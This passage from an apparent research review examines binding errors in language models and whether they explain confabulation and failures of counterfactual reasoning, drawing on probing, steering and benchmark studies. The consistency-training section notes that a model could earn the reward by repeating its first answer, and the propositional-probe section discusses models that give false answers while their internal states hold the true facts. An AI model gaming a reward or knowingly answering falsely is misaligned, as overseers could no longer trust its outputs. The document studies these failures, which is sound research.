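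Their main experiments use a simpler task. The text contains "KEY1 = [apple]" and, after some filler, "KEY2 = [banana]". After more filler, it ends with a request for KEY1 and an open bracket for the model to complete. There are about 50 candidate answers, so guessing among them succeeds about 2 per cent of the time. In most of the reported results, the filler repeats the competing wrong answer 12 times.

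Karim and colleagues sort the errors using two margins, which they calculate from the model's scores for the next token:

gate margin = highest score of any candidate − highest score of any other token

value margin = score of the correct candidate − highest score of any other candidate

A negative gate margin means that the model produced something like a punctuation mark instead of attempting an answer. If the gate margin is positive and the value margin is negative, the model chose the wrong candidate, which the paper counts as a binding error. According to the paper's text, binding errors made up 65 to 100 per cent of all errors on this task.

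| Model | Filler tokens | Accuracy (%) | Errors with a wrong candidate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 256 | 10.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 256 | 27.6 | 59.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 256 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,048 | 38.5 | 98.2 |

One of the paper's figures, 59.8, is outside that range, and the 100 per cent result for Gemma is based on about four errors in 800 trials.

The split also depends on the filler. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B got every question wrong. Wrong candidates made up 97 per cent of these errors when the filler repeated the competing answer, but none of them when it repeated a single filler token. Many of the supposed binding errors may therefore come from the model copying a frequent word. The count also does not strictly meet the first test, because a wrong candidate can be any of the 50 words, including one that the text never pairs with a key.

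For the second test, the researchers trained a probe on the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B and applied it to trials where the model had chosen the wrong candidate. With 256 tokens of filler, the probe found the right value 74 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent by chance. With 512 tokens, it found the right value 39 per cent of the time. The right value was therefore often readable but unused, like the copies of traits that Bogdan and Lindsey found in neighbouring sentences.

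It is less clear that the probe detected a pairing between key and value. As the paper presents the task, the question is always about the first key. The probe could therefore succeed if the model's state recorded only that "apple" was the first value, without linking it to KEY1. A better control would change the question and check whether the probe's output changes with it.

The researchers got some indication of where the errors arise by patching states from texts with random filler into texts whose filler repeated the wrong answer. In Gemma-2-2b-it, patching the attention output in layer 25 restored 36 per cent of the lead that the right answer had lost, while patching the multilayer perceptron in the same layer made the loss 19 per cent worse. The two components had similarly opposing effects in Qwen's last layers and less regular ones in Llama. These results place much of the damage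 from distracting filler late in the model, but they do not show that a key failed to match its value.

### Restating the pairing

In the paper's test with 1,024 tokens of filler before the question, repeating the correct pairing every 128 tokens within the filler raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400.

This seems to pass the third test, but the model can copy the value from the latest restatement without using the original pairing. The same recovery would therefore occur even if the model had lost that pairing completely. The result shows that Qwen can answer this kind of question when the evidence is close, but not that the earlier evidence was still intact.

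Restatements could also help by showing the model the format again. Karim and colleagues describe two controls for this, an irrelevant statement in the same format and a statement of the wrong value, but report no results for either.

More distance did not always lower accuracy. On more natural texts, written as notes, Gemma-2-9b-it answered correctly 33 per cent of the time with no filler and 82 per cent of the time with 2,048 tokens of it. It declined to answer about half the questions with no filler and none with 2,048 tokens. Restating the pairing raised its accuracy to at least 99.5 per cent at every length. The errors this removed were mostly refusals with no filler and all wrong answers with 2,048 tokens.

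### Using what the model already holds

A better repair would take the pairing from the model's own state. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) attempted this in *Legible Failures*, using 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion weights. Each text contained eight entities paired with eight tasks, then 64 random tokens, then a question about one entity's task. They drew new pairs for every trial, so associations from training could not reveal the right answer.

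They fitted a probe on one third of the trials, chose its layer on another third and tested it on the rest. Two models made too few errors to analyse. In the other 14, the probe found the right task on an average of 32 per cent of the trials that the model got wrong. That is 19.6 percentage points above the 12.5 per cent expected from picking one of the eight tasks at random, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 10.1 to 29.6 points. This baseline is slightly too low, because if the model's wrong answer was one of the eight, a probe that avoided it and guessed among the other seven would be right 14 per cent of the time.

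The probe found the right task on about a third of the errors on average, ranging from 8 per cent in Pythia-410M to 65 per cent in OPT-1.3B. For the other errors, the model may have lost the pairings or stored them in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

This study includes the control that the two-key experiment lacks. The researchers kept each list fixed and asked about all eight entities. The probe's answer followed the question, so it depended on the entity in the question and not just on the words in the list or their order. It beat the baseline by 0.371 on average, and did so in 15 of the 16 models. This control combined trials that the models got right and wrong, so it supports the interpretation of the errors only indirectly.

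Ravulapalli and colleagues then used the probe to change the answers, in texts with six pairs and 256 tokens of filler that resembled code:

1. Record the task that the model names and the task that the probe finds.
2. If they agree, do nothing.
3. If they differ, take the average state for each of the two tasks from the training trials, and find the direction from the model's task to the probe's.
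4. Add a vector in that direction, half as long as the current state, at the end of the question.
5. Let the remaining layers run.

The procedure, which never uses the correct label, raised accuracy by an average of 16.8 percentage points across eight models. The last column below shows the share of errors the same push fixed when the researchers aimed it at the correct task.

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Errors fixed with the correct label (%) |
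|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3 | 75.2 | 94 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3 | 69.3 | 88 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7 | 76.0 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 47.2 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0 | 41.5 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7 | 28.7 | 18 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7 | 90.7 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0 | 89.7 | 100 |

The last two models had little room to improve. DeepSeek-Coder had plenty, but even using the correct label fixed few of its errors, so the state at the chosen layer seems to have little effect on its answer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probe limited the improvement, since using the correct label fixed three times as many errors as using the label the probe chose. The procedure also made between 3 and 36 per cent of correct answers wrong, depending on the model.

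A random push of the same size fixed only 2 to 18 per cent of errors, so the direction mattered. But the directed push moves the state towards an answer without changing the labels that link an entity to its task, whereas Feng and Steinhardt changed those labels by exchanging binding IDs. The result shows that the right answer was often available in the state and that the model could give it, but does not identify the step at which the wrong pairing overrode the right one.

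In a related experiment, the researchers inserted the pairing found by the probe into the prompt just before the question. This raised accuracy in five of six models, by an average of 20.5 percentage points across all six. Inserting a wrong pairing in the same format lowered accuracy in all 18 runs, so the content of the restatement mattered, not just its form. DeepSeek-Coder gained the most, rising from 27.9 to 68.7 per cent. This gain is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the probe found the right task on only 14 per cent of the model's errors. The paper does not explain the difference.

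Disagreement between the probe and the model can also help flag wrong answers. Ravulapalli and colleagues scored each answer by the probe's confidence, making the score negative if the probe and the model disagreed. This score was 7.9 percentage points more likely than the model's own confidence to rank a random right answer above a random wrong one. Compared with another simple measure, the spread of the model's probabilities over the possible answers, the estimated gain was 2.5 points, and the true gain could be zero.

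### Overwritten and scoped bindings

The readable signal nearly vanished when the pairing was not fixed. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested texts in which a later instruction overwrites a pairing, and texts in which a pairing holds only inside a stated region. They give figures only for Pythia-1.4B. On this model's errors, the probe found the right task 30.7 per cent of the time for overwritten pairings and 28.4 per cent for scoped ones. They describe both figures as near the baseline, which would be 25 per cent if these texts contained four pairs. With fixed pairings, the probe found the right task on 64 per cent of the model's errors, against a baseline of 12.5 per cent.

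Stating in the prompt that later instructions take priority left the model's accuracy about the same, at 22.1 per cent with the rule and 24.9 per cent without it, so its errors were not simply due to lacking the rule.

A supposition has both features. "Suppose Ann loved jam" replaces Ann's taste, and the replacement holds only within the supposed case. If the model's state does not contain the supposed pairing in readable form, an error about it is not a failure to use readable information, and no repair can recover the right value from the probe. The model may never have worked out the new pairing. That would fit the evidence that models apply changes at readout, and the finding in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that Llama 3.1 70B keeps no consistent record of every box. Alternatively, the model may hold the new pairing in a form that a linear probe misses.

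The evidence is thin because the figures come from one small 2023 model that often fails even with fixed pairings. A stronger model could store an overwritten value more clearly. Still, the encouraging results on fixed pairings can't be assumed to hold for supposed ones.

### Errors that resist correction

Two other studies found that detecting an error did little to help correct it. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) gave 500 trivia questions to seven models with up to 7 billion weights. For each model, they found the direction that best separated the model's internal states before right answers from those before wrong ones, then pushed the states along that direction at six strengths. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected a single wrong answer.

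But this direction separates right answers from wrong ones in general, so pushing the state away from error cannot provide the particular city or author a question asks for. The smaller models may also have lacked the stored knowledge the questions require. GPT-2 Small answered only 13 per cent correctly. Roy and colleagues note that they pushed at a single position and layer, and that other interventions might work.

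In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that are closer to errors about a text. They asked models to find the patients who needed urgent care among 400 short case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct flagged 65 of the 144. But a probe on its internal states ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then tried four ways of correcting the missed cases.

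| Method | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing labelled medical concepts | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Changing features found by a sparse autoencoder | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching towards detected cases at layer 22 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| A strong push towards detected cases at layer 23 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

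(A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits a model's state into many features, few of which are meant to be active at once.) The last method worked best but left 76 per cent of the missed hazards uncorrected. Changing random concepts in Steerling-8B corrected 26 hazards, more than changing the relevant concepts did.

The gap between the probe and the answers may be smaller than it looks. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real messages. A probe that only told the two sources apart would rank a hazardous case above a harmless one about 83 per cent of the time. The actual probe scored 98.2, but some of its success could reflect writing style rather than the model's recognition of the danger.

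Neither study contradicts the repair result in *Legible Failures*. That repair used a specific target for each trial, and the answer was a single word from a known list. Deciding whether a patient is in danger also requires medical knowledge and inference, even if the model has correctly paired every symptom with the patient. Ravulapalli and colleagues make a similar comparison and acknowledge that they did not test their method under the other studies' conditions. Correction seems to depend on whether the state contains the specific answer and whether the layer controls the model's output.

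### Reading whole statements from a model

In 2024, Feng and colleagues built propositional probes to read out the pairings themselves. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts these with earlier probes that tested for a complete statement, such as "the chest contains a key", without using its parts.

The method first uses simple probes to find names, countries, jobs and foods in the text. It then pairs each attribute with the name whose state has the most similar binding label. To find the part of the state that holds these labels, the researchers erased the difference between two people's labels in Tulu-2-13B, so that the model could only guess. They then calculated which pairs of small changes, *x* to a name and *y* to an attribute, would bring the right answers back. If *F*(*x*, *y*) is the average probability of the right answers, the matrix

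*H* = ∇ₓ∇ᵧ*F*(*x*, *y*)

shows which directions at a name match which directions at an attribute. Fifty of the state's 5,120 dimensions were enough to exchange the labels.

To test the probes, the researchers wrote texts that each contained six facts about two people. They compared the probes with the model's own answers to questions about these facts, and counted a text as correct only if all six were right.

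| Text | Model's answers (%) | Probes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 100 | 97 |
| Short stories | 93 | 55 |
| Stories in Spanish | 40 | 26 |
| Fixed templates, told to answer the opposite | 7 | 98 |
| Short stories, told to answer the opposite | 4 | 55 |
| Spanish, after training to give wrong answers | 0 | 9 |

The instruction to "always answer the opposite" made the model's answers false but hardly affected the probes, so the pairings were intact. A binding error clearly did not cause these false answers, though the model was arguably just obeying. The 9 per cent in the last row looks low because the measure is strict. On a more lenient measure of overlap with the true facts, the probes scored 0.68 out of 1 and the model's answers scored zero.

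A gender-bias task is closer to ordinary confabulation. In the text, the nurse lives in Singapore and the CEO lives in Canada. The person in Singapore is male, and the person in Canada is female. A model that calls the CEO male has given the CEO the nurse's attribute, so its answer passes the first test, but the cause may be a stereotype learned in training.

Dai and colleagues repeated this test in 2026 with a probe based on their grid of entities and relations. They estimated the older results from a graph in the original paper.

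| Method | Text fits the stereotype (%) | Text contradicts it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 100 | 56 |
| Propositional probe, 2024 | 93 | 83 |
| Grid-based probe, 2026 | 95 | 94 |

Feng and colleagues found that their probe's accuracy dropped, and concluded that bias affects the pairing itself as well as the answer. The newer probe shows almost no drop in the same model, so the older one may have been detecting something other than the pairing. Either way, most of the bias appears to arise after the model has read the text.

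Another weakness of the original probes is that their similarity measure could not clearly separate the second person from the third in a text about three people. The probes are now mainly of historical interest, as evidence that researchers can read pairings from a model's state without relying on its answers.

### Training that rewards guessing

Confabulation also has explanations that do not involve binding. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute it to how developers train and grade models.

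The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes the model is calibrated, which roughly means its probabilities match how often things occur in the data. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything it had not learned would avoid these errors, but it would not be calibrated in this sense.

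The second part concerns why the errors survive later training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average, so it is never worse than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit. They propose subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a level of confidence stated in the instructions. The average score for guessing is then

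*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. When *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model that is 80 per cent sure would lose one point on average by guessing.

This account covers errors about the prompt as well as errors about the world. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Kalai and colleagues suggest that it erred because it processes tokens such as "EEP" rather than single letters. A related model that spelled out the word before answering got it right. In the "strawberry" example, the model counted the letters correctly and then reported the wrong number. Similar mistakes can therefore have different causes, and only the "strawberry" mistake resembles a binding error.

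Guessing and binding errors can both contribute to the same confabulation. If a weak or confused pairing kept a model from retrieving whether Ann loves pie or jam, the model could still say it doesn't know. Rewards for guessing would explain why it names a food instead. The two-key task does not separate these causes, because its prompt ends with an open bracket, which leaves the model no natural way to decline.

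### Misleading associations from training

Another rival explanation involves a different sense of "binding". In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) use the term for an association between a person and a keyword that a model learned in training, which is a form of stored knowledge.

In their main example, a model has to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The question says that the musician recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with the act All-Stars. This rules out Clapton, but the model chooses Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that "Warner Bros. Records" calls Clapton to mind more strongly than Stewart, although it fits both. They describe the competition as a product of two ratios:

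odds of the right answer = (prior strength of right ÷ wrong) × (link to the question of right ÷ wrong)

The text doesn't pair any musician with a label, so there is no pairing to correct. The error must come from information the model adds.

To test whether training creates such preferences, the researchers further trained three models on facts about 50 pairs of invented people, varying how often a fact appeared with one person and not the other. As the imbalance grew, all three models more strongly preferred the person who had appeared with the fact more often. On the researchers' scale, this preference rose from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral-3, but only from 0.00 to 0.06 in Llama-3.2.

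Strong associations do not always cause errors. In questions about scientists, removing an important keyword shifted the model's preference by 0.45 when its original answer was wrong and 0.50 when it was right. Wrong answers differed more from right ones in how keywords combined. Keywords favoured opposite answers in 19.3 per cent of pairs when the model was wrong and 13.7 per cent when it was right.

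### Which confabulations binding can explain

Tong and colleagues also sorted errors on several benchmarks into four kinds, which gives a rough idea of how many could be binding errors. On TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, 85 per cent of errors came from missing or wrong knowledge and 11 per cent from distraction by something in the question. On DROP, where the answer depends on a given passage, distraction accounted for 57 per cent. Distraction includes misleading associations and other interference as well as mixed-up pairings, so its share is at best an upper limit on binding errors. They used different rules for each benchmark and warn that the shares are not strictly comparable.

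Binding errors can explain misattribution within a text. If a summary attributes one patient's dose to another, or reports a person's old address as current, the value was in the text but the model attached it to the wrong person or time. *Legible Failures* shows that models sometimes make such errors while their state still contains the right value.

Binding errors can also produce claims containing words that appear nowhere in the text. In the text about Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, a model that exchanges the two countries will say that Alice lives in Bangkok. The city looks invented, but the model reached it by pairing Alice with the wrong country and correctly recalling that country's capital. To catch this error, a researcher applying the first test would have to check the intermediate step, the country, as well as the final word.

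Binding errors in this sense cannot explain invented facts about the world. When Kalai and colleagues asked a model for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts, although they had told it to answer only if it knew. The prompt contained no dates to mix up, though the model may have confused Kalai with someone else in its stored knowledge.

Errors involving stereotypes and familiar associations are hard to classify, because these can push a model towards a value that also belongs to someone else in the text. Random pairings or invented names help to separate the causes. If the error persists when training could not have favoured the wrong answer, the model more likely failed to use the text. If the error disappears, the association from training probably caused it.

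## Whether binding errors explain failures of counterfactual reasoning

Researchers can use invented names to distinguish a binding error from a misleading association, but many counterfactual questions concern real places and events, where the two are harder to tell apart. A model that gets such a question wrong may have mixed up pairings in the text, relied on a fact from its training instead of the premise, or drawn a bad conclusion from a premise it represented correctly. Most studies score only the final answer, so they can distinguish these errors only if each leads to a different answer.

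### Replacing one remembered fact

If Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, use this example because the answer needs one link from memory and one from the premise:

Eiffel Tower → Paris (stored knowledge)

Paris → Italy (the premise, which replaces France)

The model has to override one remembered fact and still use another. Always using the text instead of memory would not work, because the text doesn't give the city the tower is in.

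Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on yes-or-no questions about causes, where guessing would be right half the time. Each prompt told the model to assume that one event causes another. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 counterfactual examples with written reasoning.

| Premise | Example | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with stored knowledge | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90 to 100% | 90 to 100% |
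| Adds something new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60 to 75% | About 90% |
| Contradicts stored knowledge | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | Near 50% | Slightly better |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does heavy rain cause flooding? | High, with GPT-5 almost perfect | Better than the original GPT-4o |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that strong stored knowledge is hard to override, and report that answers to the contradictory questions sometimes followed the stated facts and sometimes the stored ones. But the cactus example has other possible explanations. A model that answers "no" may have dropped the premise, or it may have accepted that deserts expand and still reasoned that heavy rain harms cacti. The premise replaces only one causal link, and in the prompt the researchers invited the model to extrapolate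 beyond the text.

The errors on the questions about Timmy are also hard to explain by stored knowledge alone. The models learned nothing in training about what Timmy eats when it rains, yet those without fine-tuning got 25 to 40 per cent of these questions wrong. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the models have a weak expectation that rain does not make children eat vegetables. A failure to connect the two links would fit the result equally well.

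### What fine-tuning taught small models

Developers often train commercial models to stay consistent with known facts, which could make the models rely more on stored knowledge. To remove this influence, Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on an invented network of facts, until the models could combine two facts they had never seen combined. They then fine-tuned the models on equal numbers of three kinds of counterfactual question. The table shows real-world equivalents, with the answers two simple habits would produce.

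| Premise and question | Correct answer | Repeating the premise | Stored knowledge only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in Spain. What language do people speak there? | Spanish | Spain | French |
| Paris is in Italy. Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy | Italy | France |
| New York is in Canada. Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | France | Canada | France |

Early in fine-tuning, the models learned to repeat the place named in the premise. This gave high accuracy on questions like the one about Paris and Italy, where copying a word happens to give the right answer. The models never did well when the premise was irrelevant, although such questions made up a third of the fine-tuning data. A correct answer to the original Eiffel Tower question is therefore weak evidence that a model has reasoned.

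The models had acquired a general tendency to copy from the premise, which would lead them to answer "Canada" even if they had correctly paired New York with Canada. The answer may therefore not be a binding error, though it looks like one because the text links Canada to New York and not to the tower.

In a control, Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned the models to write out the steps of ordinary two-step questions. The models reached 100 per cent accuracy, so fine-tuning did not simply make them forget what they knew. When the researchers instead mixed counterfactual examples into the original training, accuracy approached 100 per cent even on the hardest kind of question. So a small transformer can learn when to apply a premise and when to ignore it. The models learned faster when a special token marked the counterfactual examples, perhaps because the token made it easier to separate supposed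 facts from real ones.

### The contest between stated and remembered values

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of such conflicts inside two models. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which the model can complete with the stated value, Google, or the value learned in training, Apple. GPT-2 small preferred the stated value in 96 per cent of 10,000 prompts, and Pythia-6.9B in about 70 per cent.

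The researchers measured how much each attention head raised or lowered the scores for "Google" and "Apple". In GPT-2, several heads in the later layers favoured "Google", while two others strongly favoured "Apple" by lowering the score for "Google" rather than raising the score for "Apple". All of these heads attended mainly to the word "Google".

To test these two heads, Ortu and colleagues multiplied their attention to the stated value by five. GPT-2 then preferred the remembered value in 50 per cent of cases, up from 4. The same change to three heads in Pythia raised the figure from 30 to 50 per cent. A model can therefore return to stored knowledge after it has found the stated value, which means this kind of error can occur without a lost binding. But the prompts barely test binding, because each one mentions a single product and a single company. A head could find "Google" without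 representing what Google developed.

Repeating the sentence also encourages copying. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results and then replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as which company developed the iPhone. GPT-2 then gave the remembered answer 50 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent. Much of its apparent acceptance of the new fact had come from copying the earlier sentence.

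Dotsinski and colleagues had less success controlling a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. They switched off the head that most favoured the stated value and, separately, strengthened the two that most favoured the remembered one, but the share of remembered answers rose only from 15 to 22 per cent. The important heads in GPT-2 also varied with the prompt's subject. More than half of the original prompts were about vehicles or computers, and many of these included the answer in the product's name, as in "Honda Aviator".

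Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, compared 31 models with up to 32 billion weights on a similar task. In one prompt, they stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. On average, the models gave the remembered answer 30 per cent of the time for capitals, 58 per cent for official languages and 7 per cent for company headquarters. Larger models relied more on memory, partly because they know more. The rank correlation between size and the share of remembered answers was 0.53. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights could not name any of the book authors even when the prompt contained no conflicting statement, so they had no remembered answer to give.

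The balance between text and memory also depends heavily on wording. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of remembered answers by 95 percentage points. A passage of about 120 tokens elaborating on the false claim made all 31 models more likely to accept it. Fouilhé and colleagues also cite earlier work in which heads that favoured the text and heads that favoured memory could switch roles after a slight change in the conflict, so the preference of an individual head may also depend on the prompt.

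These prompts assert something false without asking the model to suppose it. A model that answers "Warsaw" may have treated "London" as a mistake, which would often be sensible. Adding the word "suppose" removes that reason for ignoring the text. It also changes what a correct answer requires, because the model must use the stated value for one link in the Eiffel Tower question and the remembered value for the other. Strengthening every head that favours the text could repair the first link but damage the second.

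### Inferring what the text leaves unstated

Questions about numbers can remove stored knowledge from the problem. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small models on an equation with a hidden term:

*y* = β*x* + *u*

For example, *x* could be the dose of a medicine, *y* a patient's recovery score, and *u* everything else that affects this patient. Suppose other examples show that β is 2, and that a patient who received a dose of 3 scored 7. What would the score have been with a dose of 5? Miller and colleagues follow the three steps set out by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation:

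1. Infer the hidden condition from what happened: *u* = 7 − 2 · 3 = 1.
2. Change the dose to 5 and keep the hidden condition the same.
3. Predict the new score: *y* = 2 · 5 + 1 = 11.

The hidden condition makes this a question about one particular patient. Without it, the best prediction would be the average score of all patients who received a dose of 5.

Binding matters too, because the text lists several patients and the model has to use the right one. Suppose a second patient received a dose of 1 and scored 5, so that this patient's hidden condition is 3. Different mistakes would then give these answers:

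| Mistake | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Leaving out the hidden condition | 10 |
| Taking β to be 3 | 13 |
| Using the second patient's hidden condition | 13 |
| Pairing the first patient's dose with the second patient's score | 9 |

The last two are binding errors. One of them gives the same answer as a wrong estimate of β, so we could not tell from the answer alone which mistake a model had made.

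In the experiment, each prompt contained a list of *x* and *y* values, a number that identified one pair, and a new value of *x*. A transformer with 12 layers came close to the lowest possible error when the prompt contained enough examples. Other kinds of network also learned the task, but less accurately. Among transformers with eight attention heads in total, those with the heads spread over more layers generally did better, as one would expect if the task takes several steps. More varied training data also reduced the error.

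Miller and colleagues also report that a transformer without attention never learned the task. This was inevitable because such a model cannot use the earlier examples, so the result doesn't show which part of the reasoning is done by attention.

These small models had to select a pair, infer a hidden condition and apply a changed value, so transformers can learn to do all three together. But Miller and colleagues trained them specifically for this task and measured their average squared error. We can't tell from the main comparisons whether the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong pair or from poor arithmetic.

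A model can also fail at Pearl's first step without confusing any pairings. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) studies systems that predict the result of an action, such as steering a boat. If a hidden current pushed the boat off course, a question about where a different action would have taken it must assume the same current. The paper proves that models trained only on what actually happened cannot answer such questions on their own, however much data they have. Its remedy is to start from the observed outcome and add the difference between the model's predictions for the two actions:

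supposed outcome ≈ observed outcome + prediction for the other action − prediction for the actual action

Applied to the patient, this correction gives 7 + 10 − 6 = 11. In four simulators, it raised the share of variance that the predictions explained from 38–46 per cent to 86–96 per cent, without retraining. It works because the observed outcome already includes the effect of the current, which the original predictions left out. These systems work with images and actions, not text, so the proof does not apply directly to language models.

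### Open-ended questions

Many hypothetical questions people ask have no single right answer. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents WhatIfBench, a set of 220 such questions about science, history and society, built from online discussions and other public material. One example is what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread.

The benchmark averages two scores for each answer. For the process score, GPT-5.4 breaks the answer into claims and causal links, then checks whether the answer explicitly supports each link. For the other score, it marks the answer against criteria written for that question, such as staying true to the premise and covering the main mechanisms. The final scores correlated with human judgements at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human judges.

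The researchers also gave the same six models two tests with definite answers. IfQA contains short questions with a counterfactual premise, and CounterBench contains formal questions about specified causes and effects. The last two columns below cover only answers that scored under 60 on WhatIfBench, and an answer can show both faults.

| Model | WhatIfBench | IfQA (%) | CounterBench (%) | Departs from the premise (%) | Missing or unsupported causal link (%) |
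|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 | 92.6 | 83.6 | 14.5 | 49.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 | 91.9 | 80.0 | 30.3 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 56.3 | 90.0 | 78.3 | 38.8 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.1 | 90.4 | 85.7 | 35.5 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.3 | 93.0 | 76.7 | 38.8 | 59.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 38.6 | 66.5 |

All six models got about 90 per cent or more of the IfQA questions right, which qualifies the earlier finding that GPT-5 was near chance when a premise contradicted stored knowledge. The tests differ in their questions and scoring, so the gap between the results does not measure progress between models. The IfQA scores suggest that frontier models can often accept a counterfactual premise and answer a short question about it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

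On WhatIfBench, every model's weak answers were more likely to lack a causal link than to depart from the premise. If the premise is a world without smartphones, an answer in which people still order taxis by smartphone departs from it. The model may have returned to stored knowledge or failed to keep the supposed situation separate from the real one, and the benchmark doesn't distinguish between these causes. An answer that goes from "no smartphones" to "stronger local newspapers" without explaining the connection lacks a causal link, which looks more like faulty inference than faulty binding.

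But the judge also rejects a link if the answer leaves it implicit, so a missing link may reflect a poor explanation rather than poor reasoning. Presentation can affect scores considerably. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to reason explicitly about causes, its process score rose from 57.4 to 68.3 on questions about history and society, but fell from 72.8 to 64.0 on science and technology. Its overall score rose by only 2.6 points.

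### Changing a premise and changing it back

If a model can follow a supposition, it should also be able to undo one. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, turn this idea into a test called double counterfactual consistency. The model answers a question, changes something in it and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. It passes if its first and third answers agree:

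consistency = 1 if answer 1 = answer 3, and 0 otherwise

The test needs no answer key, but it can miss important errors. Suppose Ann buys three pies at £2 each, and the change raises the price to £4. The table shows what she would spend according to four models that behave differently.

| Behaviour | Original | Changed | Restored | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons correctly | £6 | £12 | £6 | Yes |
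| Ignores both changes | £6 | £6 | £6 | Yes |
| Adds instead of multiplying | £5 | £7 | £5 | Yes |
| Keeps using the changed price | £6 | £12 | £12 | No |

The test detects the model that keeps the changed price, which is a binding error, but misses the one that ignores the supposition and the one that always uses the wrong operation. Lin and colleagues intend the test to measure consistency separately from accuracy, but a model can pass without handling the changed case correctly because the test never checks the middle answer.

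Lin and colleagues used the test to try to improve six models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Phi-4. In one method, the model tried again until its first and third answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. In the other, they rewarded agreement during further training. Both methods improved most models' results on school mathematics problems with an added condition or irrelevant information. On problems that changed a piece of text in a computer program, the Llama models improved and the others got worse. On the ordinary mathematics problems, the methods did little or no better than worked examples in the prompt.

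The model can also earn the reward by repeating its first answer at the end, because it writes all three answers in one reply. Lin and colleagues had to stop training early to prevent this. Generating each answer separately would be safer, though it would take more compute.

In failed examples from Phi-4 and Qwen3 8B, the written reasoning shows that the models did not reverse the change correctly. They may have failed to retrieve the original value or misunderstood what reversing the change required. One reply from Llama 3.2 3B contains a clearer error of inference. The model had the correct numbers to compare, but concluded that 55 was at least as large as 63 and gave the wrong answer. It later restated the change instead of reversing it. These are a few selected examples, so they show that both kinds of error occur but not how often.

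### An experiment that could decide

Binding errors could explain some of these failures, but researchers can rarely identify them from a model's final answers or written reasoning. A better test would be to read which value the model has bound to each variable while it reasons from a supposition, and to correct any errors. Existing experiments include most of the steps this requires, but none of the studies discussed here combines them.

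In the work closest to testing whether binding errors explain failures of counterfactual reasoning, Steele and colleagues controlled whether models reported an object's real or supposed colour. However, reporting a colour requires no further inference. Their experiment on who should receive an object did require an inference, but it used only real colours.

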